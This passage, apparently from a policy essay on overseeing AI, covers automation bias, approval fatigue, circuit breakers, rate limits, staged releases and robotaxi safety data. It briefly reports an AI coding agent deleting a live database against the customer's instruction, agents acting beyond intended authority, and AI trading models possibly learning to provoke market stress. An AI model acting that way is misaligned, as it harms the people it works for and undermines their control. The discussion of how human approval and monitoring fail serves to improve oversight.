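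A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If both rely on the same outdated wiki, they may miss the same faults, as the two seals on *Challenger*'s booster failed together. Amazon tightened its automated checks when it added reviewers, so even a sharp fall in outages would not show how much the extra reviewers had contributed.

### Why people miss errors

The main objection to approval rules is that people often fail to catch a machine's errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators with the rest, which are often the hardest. Better automation gives operators less practice at running the process by hand, so they lose the skill they need to take over when something unusual goes wrong. They also have to watch a machine that almost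 always works, and Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep up that kind of attention for more than about half an hour.

Experiments have confirmed that automation bias can be large. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, half of them with an automated aid that sometimes failed. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid wrongly prompted them to act, they did so about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

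Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too, though less often. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced chose correctly 82 and 46 percent of the time, respectively. All the radiologists saw suggestions, so the study does not show how well they would have done without any.

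Supervisors who notice a problem also need time to take control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over from an automated car when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about half a mile in 25.7 seconds. Drivers might hurry more in an emergency, but they would also have to work out what was wrong.

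There is some evidence that doctors lose skill after they start using AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced physicians at four Polish centers. Before the centers introduced AI, the physicians found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. Afterward, they found them in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. The researchers did not randomly assign physicians to use AI, so differences in patients or workload might explain part of the fall.

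Human approval did not prevent a Patriot missile defense battery from shooting down a British Tornado jet on March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq. The battery's computer classified the jet as a missile aimed at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide and lacked a clear picture of the air traffic around them. They fired, killing both people on board. The person who approved the shot got most of their information from the same computer that had misclassified the jet.

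Commanders then told Patriot crews to keep their launchers on standby. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that on April 2, a false missile track appeared on a battery's screens. An officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers, but did not order them to fire. The crew thought they could still decide whether to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, and the missiles killed a US Navy pilot. Ding's explanation, poor communication between users and developers, fits both cases, because better displays or clearer modes might have saved the pilots without changing who approved the shot.

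### Approving the work of AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that AI agents make these problems worse. An agent produces plans, explanations and records of its actions faster than anyone can read them. The person who approves its steps is usually also the person who wants the job finished. After many routine requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which the researchers call "approval fatigue." They cite a study in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

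The paper also describes how bad approvals could make later ones worse. Developers may use people's approvals to train an agent. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will lead the agent to write more of them, and reviewers will have even less reason to look closely. This is plausible, but the paper does not show that it has happened in a deployed system.

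Some people expect the problem to fade as users get used to agents, as they did with search engines. The 2026 paper disagrees because a person can judge a search result before acting on it, while an agent may already be several steps into a plan. This distinction is fair, but it depends on the agent's permissions. If an agent can only draft a plan, a person can judge the plan before acting on it, much as with a search result.

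Nobody yet knows how large these effects are in a real control room. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. Students in a laboratory have less training and less at stake than grid operators, but grid operators work long shifts in which almost nothing goes wrong, the condition Bainbridge worried about most.

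### Blame and false reassurance

An approval rule that stops no errors can still do harm by shifting blame to the person who approves. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that this person can protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where early accounts emphasized the operators' mistakes over the misleading controls.

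This affects safety as well as fairness. If a power company can blame the employee who clicked "approve," it has less reason to fix the screen that misled them. The employee may also approve whatever the AI recommends, because following the machine is easier to defend than overruling it.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that they require oversight that, according to research, people cannot reliably provide. The policies may then make a flawed algorithm look acceptable because a person is nominally in charge. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopted it.

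Green's proposal reverses the burden of proof in a bill like SB 833. Under that bill, an agency could have complied by having a person approve each action, even if that person never caught a mistake. The bill's annual assessments might have exposed the problem, but only after the system was in use. Green's approach would be slower and more expensive, and agencies might keep worse manual procedures while they gathered the evidence. That delay is easier to justify for a system that could black out a city than for one that sorts mail.

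### How approval can tighten coupling

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street. Waymo said in a blog post a few days later that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

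A confirmation request normally adds slack. The car waits a few seconds while a person looks at the situation, and the delay matters to hardly anyone. During the power cut, cars across the city were all waiting for the same staff. The need for approval connected cars that otherwise had little to do with one another, because each car's delay depended on how many others were in the queue. Stopped cars also held up the traffic behind them.

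Remote staff can quickly become the bottleneck for a whole fleet of cars, even if they are normally idle half the time. Suppose they can answer 60 requests a minute and normally receive 30. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 120 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait another ten minutes.

Waymo said it had adopted the confirmation requests out of caution early on, and would now give its cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. Requiring less approval would loosen the coupling and should shorten the queue, but it would also remove a check from situations that the company once thought needed one. Waymo could instead hire more staff for emergencies, or have cars pull out of traffic before requesting help. Either would keep the check, though spare staff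 are expensive and cars may have nowhere to pull over on a blocked street.

A power grid could have the same problem if every agent on it needed approval from one control room, because a storm would produce the most requests when the staff were busiest. An approval rule therefore needs to be tested at the peak rate of requests, not the average.

### Making approval more effective

The most direct way to improve human approval is to require it for fewer actions. An operator who receives 400 requests in an eight-hour shift has at most 72 seconds for each. If software handles the routine requests and leaves 20, the operator has up to 24 minutes for each. Mitchell and colleagues (2026) recommend reserving people's attention for decisions that need judgment, letting them review related actions together, and having software check the rest. But someone may classify a risky action as routine, so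 the list of routine actions deserves at least as much scrutiny as the individual approvals.

People also do better when they have to think before they see the AI's answer. The same paper suggests that reviewers record their own view first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several such methods in an experiment with 199 people. People were less likely to accept wrong AI suggestions with these methods than with ordinary explanations, but they liked the methods less. A company that chooses software by employee satisfaction may therefore reject the safer design. These methods also take time, so they suit decisions that can wait.

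Narrow permissions work even when nobody is paying attention. The online publication The Stack reports that a tool Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs went down in December 2025. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent fix a problem without intervening. Amazon instead blamed an engineer's use of a role with broader access than expected. If Amazon is right, narrower access could have prevented the outage whether the engineer or the agent made the mistake. The company responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems.

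Another method is to make an AI's actions expire unless a person confirms them. An agent managing a power grid could reroute power for ten minutes, after which the equipment would return to its old settings if no one had confirmed the change. Network engineers already use this method on Juniper Networks routers, which can undo a change unless the engineer confirms it within a set time, ten minutes by default. Expiry lets the agent act quickly without treating a supervisor's failure to respond as permanent approval. The method works only if the old settings are still safe. If the original power line has burned out in the meantime, switching back to it could cause a second failure.

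Organizations can also protect people's skills. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular work without AI, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and approvers who do not benefit from saying yes. These measures take staff time, which companies often adopt AI to save. A utility that counts the savings from an agent but not the cost of maintaining its supervisors' skills will overestimate what the agent is worth.

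### Real limits and formalities

Approval limits an AI only if the AI cannot act without it. An instruction telling an agent to ask first is weaker than a switch that stays locked until a person enters a code. It must also be safe to wait for the person's decision. The approver needs enough time and skill to judge the proposal, some information that did not come from the AI, and the freedom to refuse without punishment. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to refuse, but too little time and information to use it well.

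Companies can test approvers with deliberately wrong recommendations during real shifts as well as in a simulator. Airports test screeners this way by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. For a grid agent, supervisors could add bad recommendations to the approval queue and block the equipment from carrying them out. If an operator caught 18 of 20, their true detection rate would probably be between 68 and 99 percent. A short test can therefore identify very poor oversight but cannot certify excellent oversight. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could turn such monitoring into workplace surveillance, or that staff could learn to do well on the measure without doing the job better.

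The test should also count sound actions that the approver refuses. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a year, of which 10 are dangerous. An approver who catches eight of the 10 removes most of the danger. But an approver who catches only one, and wrongly refuses 1 percent of the sound actions, stops one possible accident and blocks about 100 useful actions. Some of those refusals could themselves cause accidents, as the operators' intervention did at Three Mile Island.

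If approvers cannot pass such a test, the company should remove the permission, make the action reversible, or slow the process enough that a person has time to judge the action.

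## Limiting how fast AI may act

Limiting how fast an AI system acts reduces the number of mistakes it can make before someone stops it. This can help even when nobody checks individual actions, so it is a useful backup where approvers are tired or rushed. How much it helps depends on how long people take to notice a fault and shut the system down.

### Speed and the number of errors

Suppose a fault makes every action of an AI system wrong, and staff take ten minutes to notice and stop it. A system that acts 100 times a second would take 60,000 wrong actions in that time, while one limited to an action every ten seconds would take 60. Speed matters even for a system that is only occasionally wrong. As Bianchi and colleagues point out, a model with the same error rate as a person makes more errors in the same time if it works faster.

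A company can turn this calculation around to choose a limit:

maximum rate = tolerable harm ÷ (harm per wrong action × time to notice and stop)

For example, a company that can tolerate 30 wrong refunds and needs ten minutes to stop its AI agent should limit the agent to three refunds a minute. Faster detection is an alternative to slowing the AI, since better alarms that cut the ten minutes to five would let the company allow six refunds a minute at the same risk.

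The formula doesn't help if a single action can do more harm than the company can tolerate. In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to make no changes. The customer restored the data. Had there been no backup, making the agent wait ten seconds before its next action would not have reduced the loss. Actions like this need to be approved first, delayed so that someone can cancel them, or banned.

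Slowing a system can also delay detection. Suppose staff notice a fault only after 50 errors and then need five minutes to stop the system. At 100 errors a second, they notice after half a second, and the system makes about 30,000 errors before it stops. At one error every ten seconds, they notice after more than eight minutes, and the system makes 80. The slow system does far less damage per fault, but the fault lasts longer. That could matter if the harm grows with time, as when a wrong setting slowly overheats a transformer.

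Even if each agent's speed is limited, the group may still act fast, since a thousand agents that each act once every ten seconds together take 100 actions a second. The calculation also leaves out the harm from correct actions that come too late. For example, a grid agent that may open only one switch every five minutes cannot stop a failure that spreads in two minutes.

Financial markets offer the best evidence on speed limits, because computers there have spent two decades trading faster than people can react, and exchanges keep precise records. Most of the trading programs followed fixed rules written by people and were not AI in the modern sense, so their history is a better guide to the effects of speed than to the kinds of mistakes AI makes.

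### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and then recovered in a little over half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to that account, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares.

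The company used a program that was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It therefore sold faster as other traders became more active, even if they were only passing contracts back and forth. In 13 minutes it sold about 35,000 contracts. By then, standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level at the start of the day.

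At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. It then reopened trading with an auction that set a single starting price. Prices steadied and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credited the pause with giving traders time to enter the orders that led to the recovery.

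Five seconds is too short for most people to work out why a market is crashing. The pause probably helped because buy orders could accumulate while the selling stopped, and programs could have entered many of those orders. Prices might also have recovered without the pause. Trading in individual shares, which the pause did not cover, became more chaotic. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60 percent above or below those at 2:40.

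Politicians blamed high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms traded E-minis in much the same way during the crash as on the three days before. The firms that normally acted as intermediaries between buyers and sellers, including slower ones, never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The flash crash is a fairly good example of a normal accident because the selling program and the fast traders' programs worked as intended, but the market had too little slack to absorb their combined effect.

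### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old trading function, which the eighth server still contained. In 2005, Knight had moved the check that stopped the function once a customer's order was filled, and had never retested the function. The server therefore kept sending orders, turning 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second.

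Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers fail in the same way. Knight had no written instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so the technicians tried to repair it while it was still trading.

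Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. By the end, it had bought or sold about $6.65 billion of shares that it did not want to hold. At an even pace, it would have passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic cutoff at that point could have prevented nearly all of the loss without anyone needing to understand the fault.

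The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the servers could have averted Knight's accident, which puts it closer to a component failure accident than to a normal accident. A cutoff works the same way for both, which is one of its main advantages. Federal rules already required brokers to have such controls, so Knight's loss is evidence that someone has to test whether a limit stops the system.

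### Price swings too fast for people

Smaller crashes and spikes happen far more often. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) reports 18,520 of them between January 2006 and February 2011, about 14 per trading day. In each, a share's price moved at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8 percent in total, in under 1.5 seconds. A chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to realize that her king is in checkmate, according to the paper's earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012).

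They explain the swings with a model of traders who choose among strategies. Very fast programs have to be simple, so many use the same few strategies and buy and sell together. In the model, quadrupling the number of traders makes price swings about four times as large when strategies are crowded, but only about twice as large when they are diverse. Adding traders with different strategies could therefore reduce the swings without slowing anyone down.

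Later research casts doubt on how much of this is due to machines. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, applied the same kind of definition to 100 heavily traded US stocks in each of two years. They found 526 swings in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, though 444 of the 2021 swings were in American Airlines shares on a single day of frenzied buying. They think most swings begin when traders cancel orders, which leaves so few offers near the current price that one large trade can move the price a long way. People can cause such swings as well as programs can, but in either case the swing ends before anyone can step in.

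### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker automatically halts activity when a measurement crosses a set limit. US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell by more than 22 percent in a day. In the flash crash of May 2010, the index fell by about 9 percent. The lowest threshold for a halt was 10 percent, so trading in shares continued.

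Regulators later lowered the threshold. A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13 percent fall stops it again, and a 20 percent fall closes the market for the day. Within weeks of the flash crash, the SEC was also working with exchanges on a rule to pause trading in any single stock whose price moved too far. Under the current version, trading usually stops for five minutes if a stock stays at the edge of its permitted price range for 15 seconds.

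The market-wide breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. Shares kept falling after some of these halts, and on March 16 the S&P 500 closed down 12 percent. Investors had good reason to think companies were worth less, and a halt can only give them time to consider the news and find buyers, so the further falls don't show that the breaker failed. Halts are more likely to reverse a fall that has no cause outside the market, as in 2010.

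China's experience was much worse. In January 2016, it introduced a breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large companies moved by 5 percent, and for the rest of the day when the index moved by 7 percent. Falling prices triggered both halts on the first trading day, January 4. On January 7, the index fell by 5 percent within 15 minutes of the market's opening. When trading resumed, the decline reached 7 percent in a minute or two. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening.

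The regulators said the breaker had created a "magnet effect," though it was not the main cause of the fall. Investors who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins, which pushes the price toward the limit. China's design made the problem worse because its two thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart, compared with 6 in the United States. After the first halt, investors knew that a small further fall would stop them from selling until the next day. But Chinese shares continued to fall later that month without the breaker, so the breaker cannot explain the whole decline. In the United States, a working group of exchanges and trading firms found no significant magnet effect in March 2020.

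Circuit breakers can also disrupt one another, just as other safety devices can add complexity. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds. Traders normally judged the value of many of these funds from the prices of the shares they held. Each pause was reasonable alone, but together the pauses left traders without some of the prices they needed to value the funds reliably, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

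The length of a halt is hard to choose too. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the five-second futures pause had worked well in 2010, but might be too short after major news. A longer pause gives people more time to think, but it also stops them from selling for longer, so they have more reason to rush to sell before it starts.

The magnet effect occurs only when participants lose by acting last. A power company's own agent has no reason to hurry before an automatic shutdown unless its goal rewards finishing more work. Competing agents that trade electricity would have the same reason to hurry as human investors, and might calculate much more accurately how close the market is to a halt.

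### Speed bumps and batch auctions

Exchanges can also slow trading at all times. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes a speed bump at the US exchange IEX that delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds, or 0.00035 seconds. This gives the exchange time to update the prices of some waiting orders before faster traders can exploit the old prices.

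The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a larger change in 2015. Most exchanges handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When news raises the value of a share, the fastest trader can buy it at the old price before the seller has withdrawn the offer. So each firm has to buy faster equipment to avoid losing to the others, even though they could all save money by staying slow.

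Budish, Cramton and Shim propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second (*Optimal Rebate Design*, 2025), and execute them together at a single price. Arriving a microsecond earlier would bring no advantage within the same batch, so firms would have to compete on price.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) estimated what the current system costs. It used nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade, which ordinary market data omit. Traders raced to trade a typical large company's shares about 537 times a day. The winner most often led by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the average race was worth about £2. But races made up roughly a fifth of trading volume. The paper estimated that eliminating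 them would cut investors' trading costs by 17 percent, and that about $5 billion a year was at stake in stock markets worldwide.

The $5 billion is what firms compete for in these races, not the cost of crashes. It suggests that the last few microseconds of speed are worth little to society, so little would be lost by limiting them. This reasoning does not apply where speed itself protects people, such as in disconnecting a damaged power line.

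A batch auction every tenth of a second would also be too fast for a person to supervise, since six auctions would pass within even the grandmaster's 0.65-second reaction time. Batching and speed bumps change the incentives of trading programs that people still couldn't supervise, while a halt interrupts a failure that has already begun.

Evidence on how well batching works is mixed. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that major exchanges have not adopted the proposal, but Taiwan's exchange ran an auction every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading in March 2020. Aldridge reports that the switch made trading easier and prices more accurate for small and medium-sized companies, with little effect on the accuracy of large companies' prices. The World Federation of Exchanges' *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than in Auctions?* also favors continuous trading,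 but it is an analysis by Citadel Securities, a trading firm that profits from fast trading. Other researchers found that trading costs rose sharply on the day of the switch, as Budish and his colleagues' theory predicts. The switch coincided with the start of the pandemic, so all of these results are hard to interpret.

European exchanges run short auctions alongside continuous trading, and *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) reports that these auctions have grown in recent years. Aldridge cites a review by the European Union's market regulator that found 99.9 percent of orders in such auctions took their prices from other markets. If every market used auctions, those outside prices would not exist, so Europe's experience cannot show what would happen then. Auctions also make all traders wait, including those with urgent reasons to buy or sell. These studies mostly measured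 trading costs and prices, and leave open whether auctions would prevent crashes.

### What regulators expect from AI trading

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and all sell at once in a crisis. The same crowding occurs in Johnson and colleagues' model, where programs share a simple strategy instead of an AI model. The committee also warned that an AI model might learn that market stress is profitable and then act to make stress more likely, a danger that fixed-rule programs did not pose. A speed limit would not remove that incentive, but it could reduce the damage the model did before someone noticed.

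FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, warned in its oversight report for 2026 that AI agents could act without human approval or beyond the authority their users intended, and suggested that firms consider restricting what agents can do. In January 2026, a UK parliamentary committee called on the Bank of England and the country's financial conduct regulator to run stress tests designed for AI. Such tests could show whether agents from different firms sell in response to the same signal. If they do, each firm's own speed limit may be too loose, because selling at a rate that is harmless for one firm could overwhelm the market when fifty firms do it at once.

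### Caps and delays for AI agents

Companies can adapt these methods to AI agents outside finance. The simplest is to cap how many actions an agent may take, or how much money it may spend, in a given period. A common way to cap actions is to give the agent a stock of permits, each good for one action, and replace used permits at a steady rate. With a stock of 20 and a new permit every ten seconds, an agent could take 20 actions at once in an emergency, but no more than 80 in the first ten minutes.

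A cap on the number of payments would still let an agent make a few very large ones. A limit on total spending prevents this, and also keeps small payments from adding up, as they did in Ma and colleagues' simulation. But software outside the agent has to block the next payment once the total is reached. A figure on a monitoring screen is not enough, as Knight's unconnected $2 million limit showed.

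Caps can also stop an agent when people need it most. After a storm, a grid agent may need to open more switches in an hour than it usually opens in a month. The company could let a supervisor raise the cap temporarily, but supervisors may get used to raising it. A safer rule would let them raise it only for a fixed time and only for actions that staff can undo.

Irreversible actions need a delay of their own. Amazon's cloud service, for example, makes customers wait between 7 and 30 days before it destroys an encryption key, because without the key nobody can read the data it protects. During the wait, nobody can use the key, but it can be recovered, so anyone who still depends on it should find out before it is destroyed. An AI agent could delete files the same way, by moving them to an archive that software empties a month later. Storing the files costs money, but the delay hardly slows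 the agent's other work.

Delays are less useful when conditions change while the agent waits. A decision to shut a floodgate may be right when the agent makes it and wrong an hour later. In such cases, the agent or separate software should check the conditions again before the agent acts.

### Staged releases

A speed limit can also apply to changes in the software itself. On July 19, 2024, the company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty data file for its security program. The file made the program look for a 21st item in a list that had only 20, and Windows computers running it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already crashed. The failure grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. Many machines could not restart properly, so staff had to repair them by hand.

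CrowdStrike had let customers delay new versions of its program, but it sent data files of this kind to everyone at once. In a staged release, a company sends a change to a small group first and waits before sending it to the rest. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of the affected computers and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company adopted staged releases for these files after the failure.

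The wait can be harmful when a change fixes something urgent. If criminals are already exploiting a security flaw, a two-hour delay leaves 99 percent of customers exposed for two more hours. A company can shorten the wait in such cases, but sending an untested fix to everyone at once could crash all customers' systems, including those the attack would not have reached.

A staged rollout can also fail to reveal a fault. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time, over several days. But the trading program that used the code did not begin until August 1, so the early stages could not expose the problem. An AI model for power grids could run for three months at one company without trouble and still fail in the first winter storm. Developers would need to simulate storms during the trial, or extend it until that company had been through one.

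Releasing updates in stages limits common-mode failure when AI performs critical functions. If a hundred utilities rely on one company's model, a bad update could mislead all of them on the same day. Releasing it to five utilities first would leave the other 95 able to send staff or power to affected neighbors. This works best if the first five are spread across regions, since five utilities on the same stretch of grid could fail together.

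### Flash wars

Scharre's *Army of None* applies the lesson of the flash crash to war. He argues that rival armies' autonomous weapons could react to one another in ways neither side planned, and turn a minor incident into a "flash war" before commanders could intervene. For example, a patrol drone might treat another country's warning maneuver as an attack and fire. The other side's drones would fire back, its cyber defenses might strike the network controlling the first drone, and leaders on both sides would learn of the fighting only after people had died.

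Horowitz and colleagues write that such escalation could be accidental, if a weapon malfunctions or someone makes an error, or inadvertent, if a state acts deliberately without knowing that it has crossed a rival's red line. Testing could reduce malfunctions, but inadvertent escalation would be harder to prevent because no army can test its weapons against a rival's secret software.

The comparison with markets is weakest on how to stop a failure. In 2010, one exchange could pause all E-mini trading because every trade went through its computers. It could also rely on each trader to accept the pause, and exchanges could later cancel the worst trades. Rival armies have no exchange between them, and neither can switch off the other's weapons. If one side stops first, it may fear that the other will use the pause to attack. Scharre himself stresses that nobody can call a time-out in war.

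Militaries also differ from markets in ways that make a flash war less likely. Fast trading programs interact millions of times a day, while rival military forces seldom come into close contact. Aircraft and ships take minutes or hours to reach their targets, however fast their computers are, which leaves some time to intervene. Cyber weapons are more like trading programs, because they can cross the world in under a second and may spread to systems their makers did not intend to attack. Markets have had thousands of ultrafast swings, but there has been no known flash war, so the argument that one could happen rests on the analogy with markets and the reasoning behind it.

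A false alarm in 1983 shows the value of slack. Soviet warning computers reported, with the highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought the odds of a real attack were about even and reported a malfunction. He had minutes to decide because the missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive. A system built to respond within seconds would not have given him that time.

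But a delay can also be set up so that disaster follows if no one responds. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the Soviet Union reportedly built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if a surprise attack killed its leaders. If the system detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the military's general staff, it would wait between about 15 minutes and an hour for an order to halt. A broken communication link could have blocked that order. It is safer to require permission for an irreversible act than to let the weapon proceed unless someone objects.

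An army can limit its own weapons without an outside body to enforce the limit, just as the trading firm Knight Capital could have stopped its losses with a cutoff in its own software. For example, the army could cap the number of shots a drone may fire before a commander renews its authority. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons sets a limit of this type, requiring weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area their commanders intend, or else to stop or get further instructions.

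If only one side limits how fast its drones may act, it risks being overwhelmed by an enemy whose drones do not have to pause. This risk is lower in peacetime patrols than in battle, so armies could keep strict limits on weapons near a rival's forces and loosen them only after leaders had decided to fight. Rivals could also agree in advance on signals for telling each other's commanders that a drone has malfunctioned, and the incident channel that China and the United States agreed to set up in 2026 might carry these signals. Because people need minutes to write and understand a message, the weapons would already need limits that slow them enough for it to arrive in time.

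## Benefits given up and new risks created by restriction

When a regulator keeps AI out of a job, people or older software do the job instead, and they fail too. In August 2003, alarm software in an Ohio control room stopped working and the operators didn't notice. They missed the early signs of a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. To judge whether a restriction does more good than harm, a regulator has to compare AI with whatever would replace it, including the rare disasters each could cause.

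### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless taxis provide some of the best data for such a comparison. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 3 instead of 58) and 82 percent fewer crashes causing any injury. The human figures come from police reports in the areas where Waymo operates, with more weight given to the places where its cars drive most. The improvement is especially large at intersections, where *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, found 96 percent fewer injury crashes.

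The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The researchers could not make this comparison for other companies because those companies do not publish their mileage.

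Newer human-driven cars with automatic braking and similar aids are a tougher standard for self-driving cars than the average human driver, who is fairly easy to beat because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's cars had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than the latest human-driven cars.

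Robotaxis most directly replace professional drivers, and the evidence comparing the two is poor. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) describes a report that put Waymo's rate of serious crashes at 1.5 times that of New York City's for-hire drivers. That rate was based on only three Waymo crashes, and the researchers later retracted their safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data.

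Fatal crashes are too rare to show yet whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them per mile than human drivers do. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman calculates that a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it averages at least 100 million miles between fatal crashes. He considers 100 million miles a rough figure for human drivers. Waymo's record through June 2026 covers slightly less than 300 million miles.

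### Failures that crash rates miss

Crash rates also leave out failures that stop many cars at once without a collision. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites local media reports that some passengers were stuck inside for nearly two hours. China then stopped issuing new licenses for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, some of Waymo's stalled cars blocked one another. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a company that manages each car separately, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a technology law center.

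A good safety record in one setting may also be weak evidence of safety in another. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and its cities have little snow. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall, made because some cars had driven past closure signs into freeway construction zones. The problem recurred, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 9, 2026. Starting November 11, California barred the cars from its freeways. The new recall covered all 4,488 vehicles in the fleet because they share the faulty software.

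None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they hardly offset 55 fewer serious crashes. The case for allowing Waymo's cars on ordinary streets is strong. But the taxi record is a poor guide to what a shared flaw would do in power grids or ventilators because, unlike taxis, they can't usually stop without killing someone.

### Screening and diagnosis

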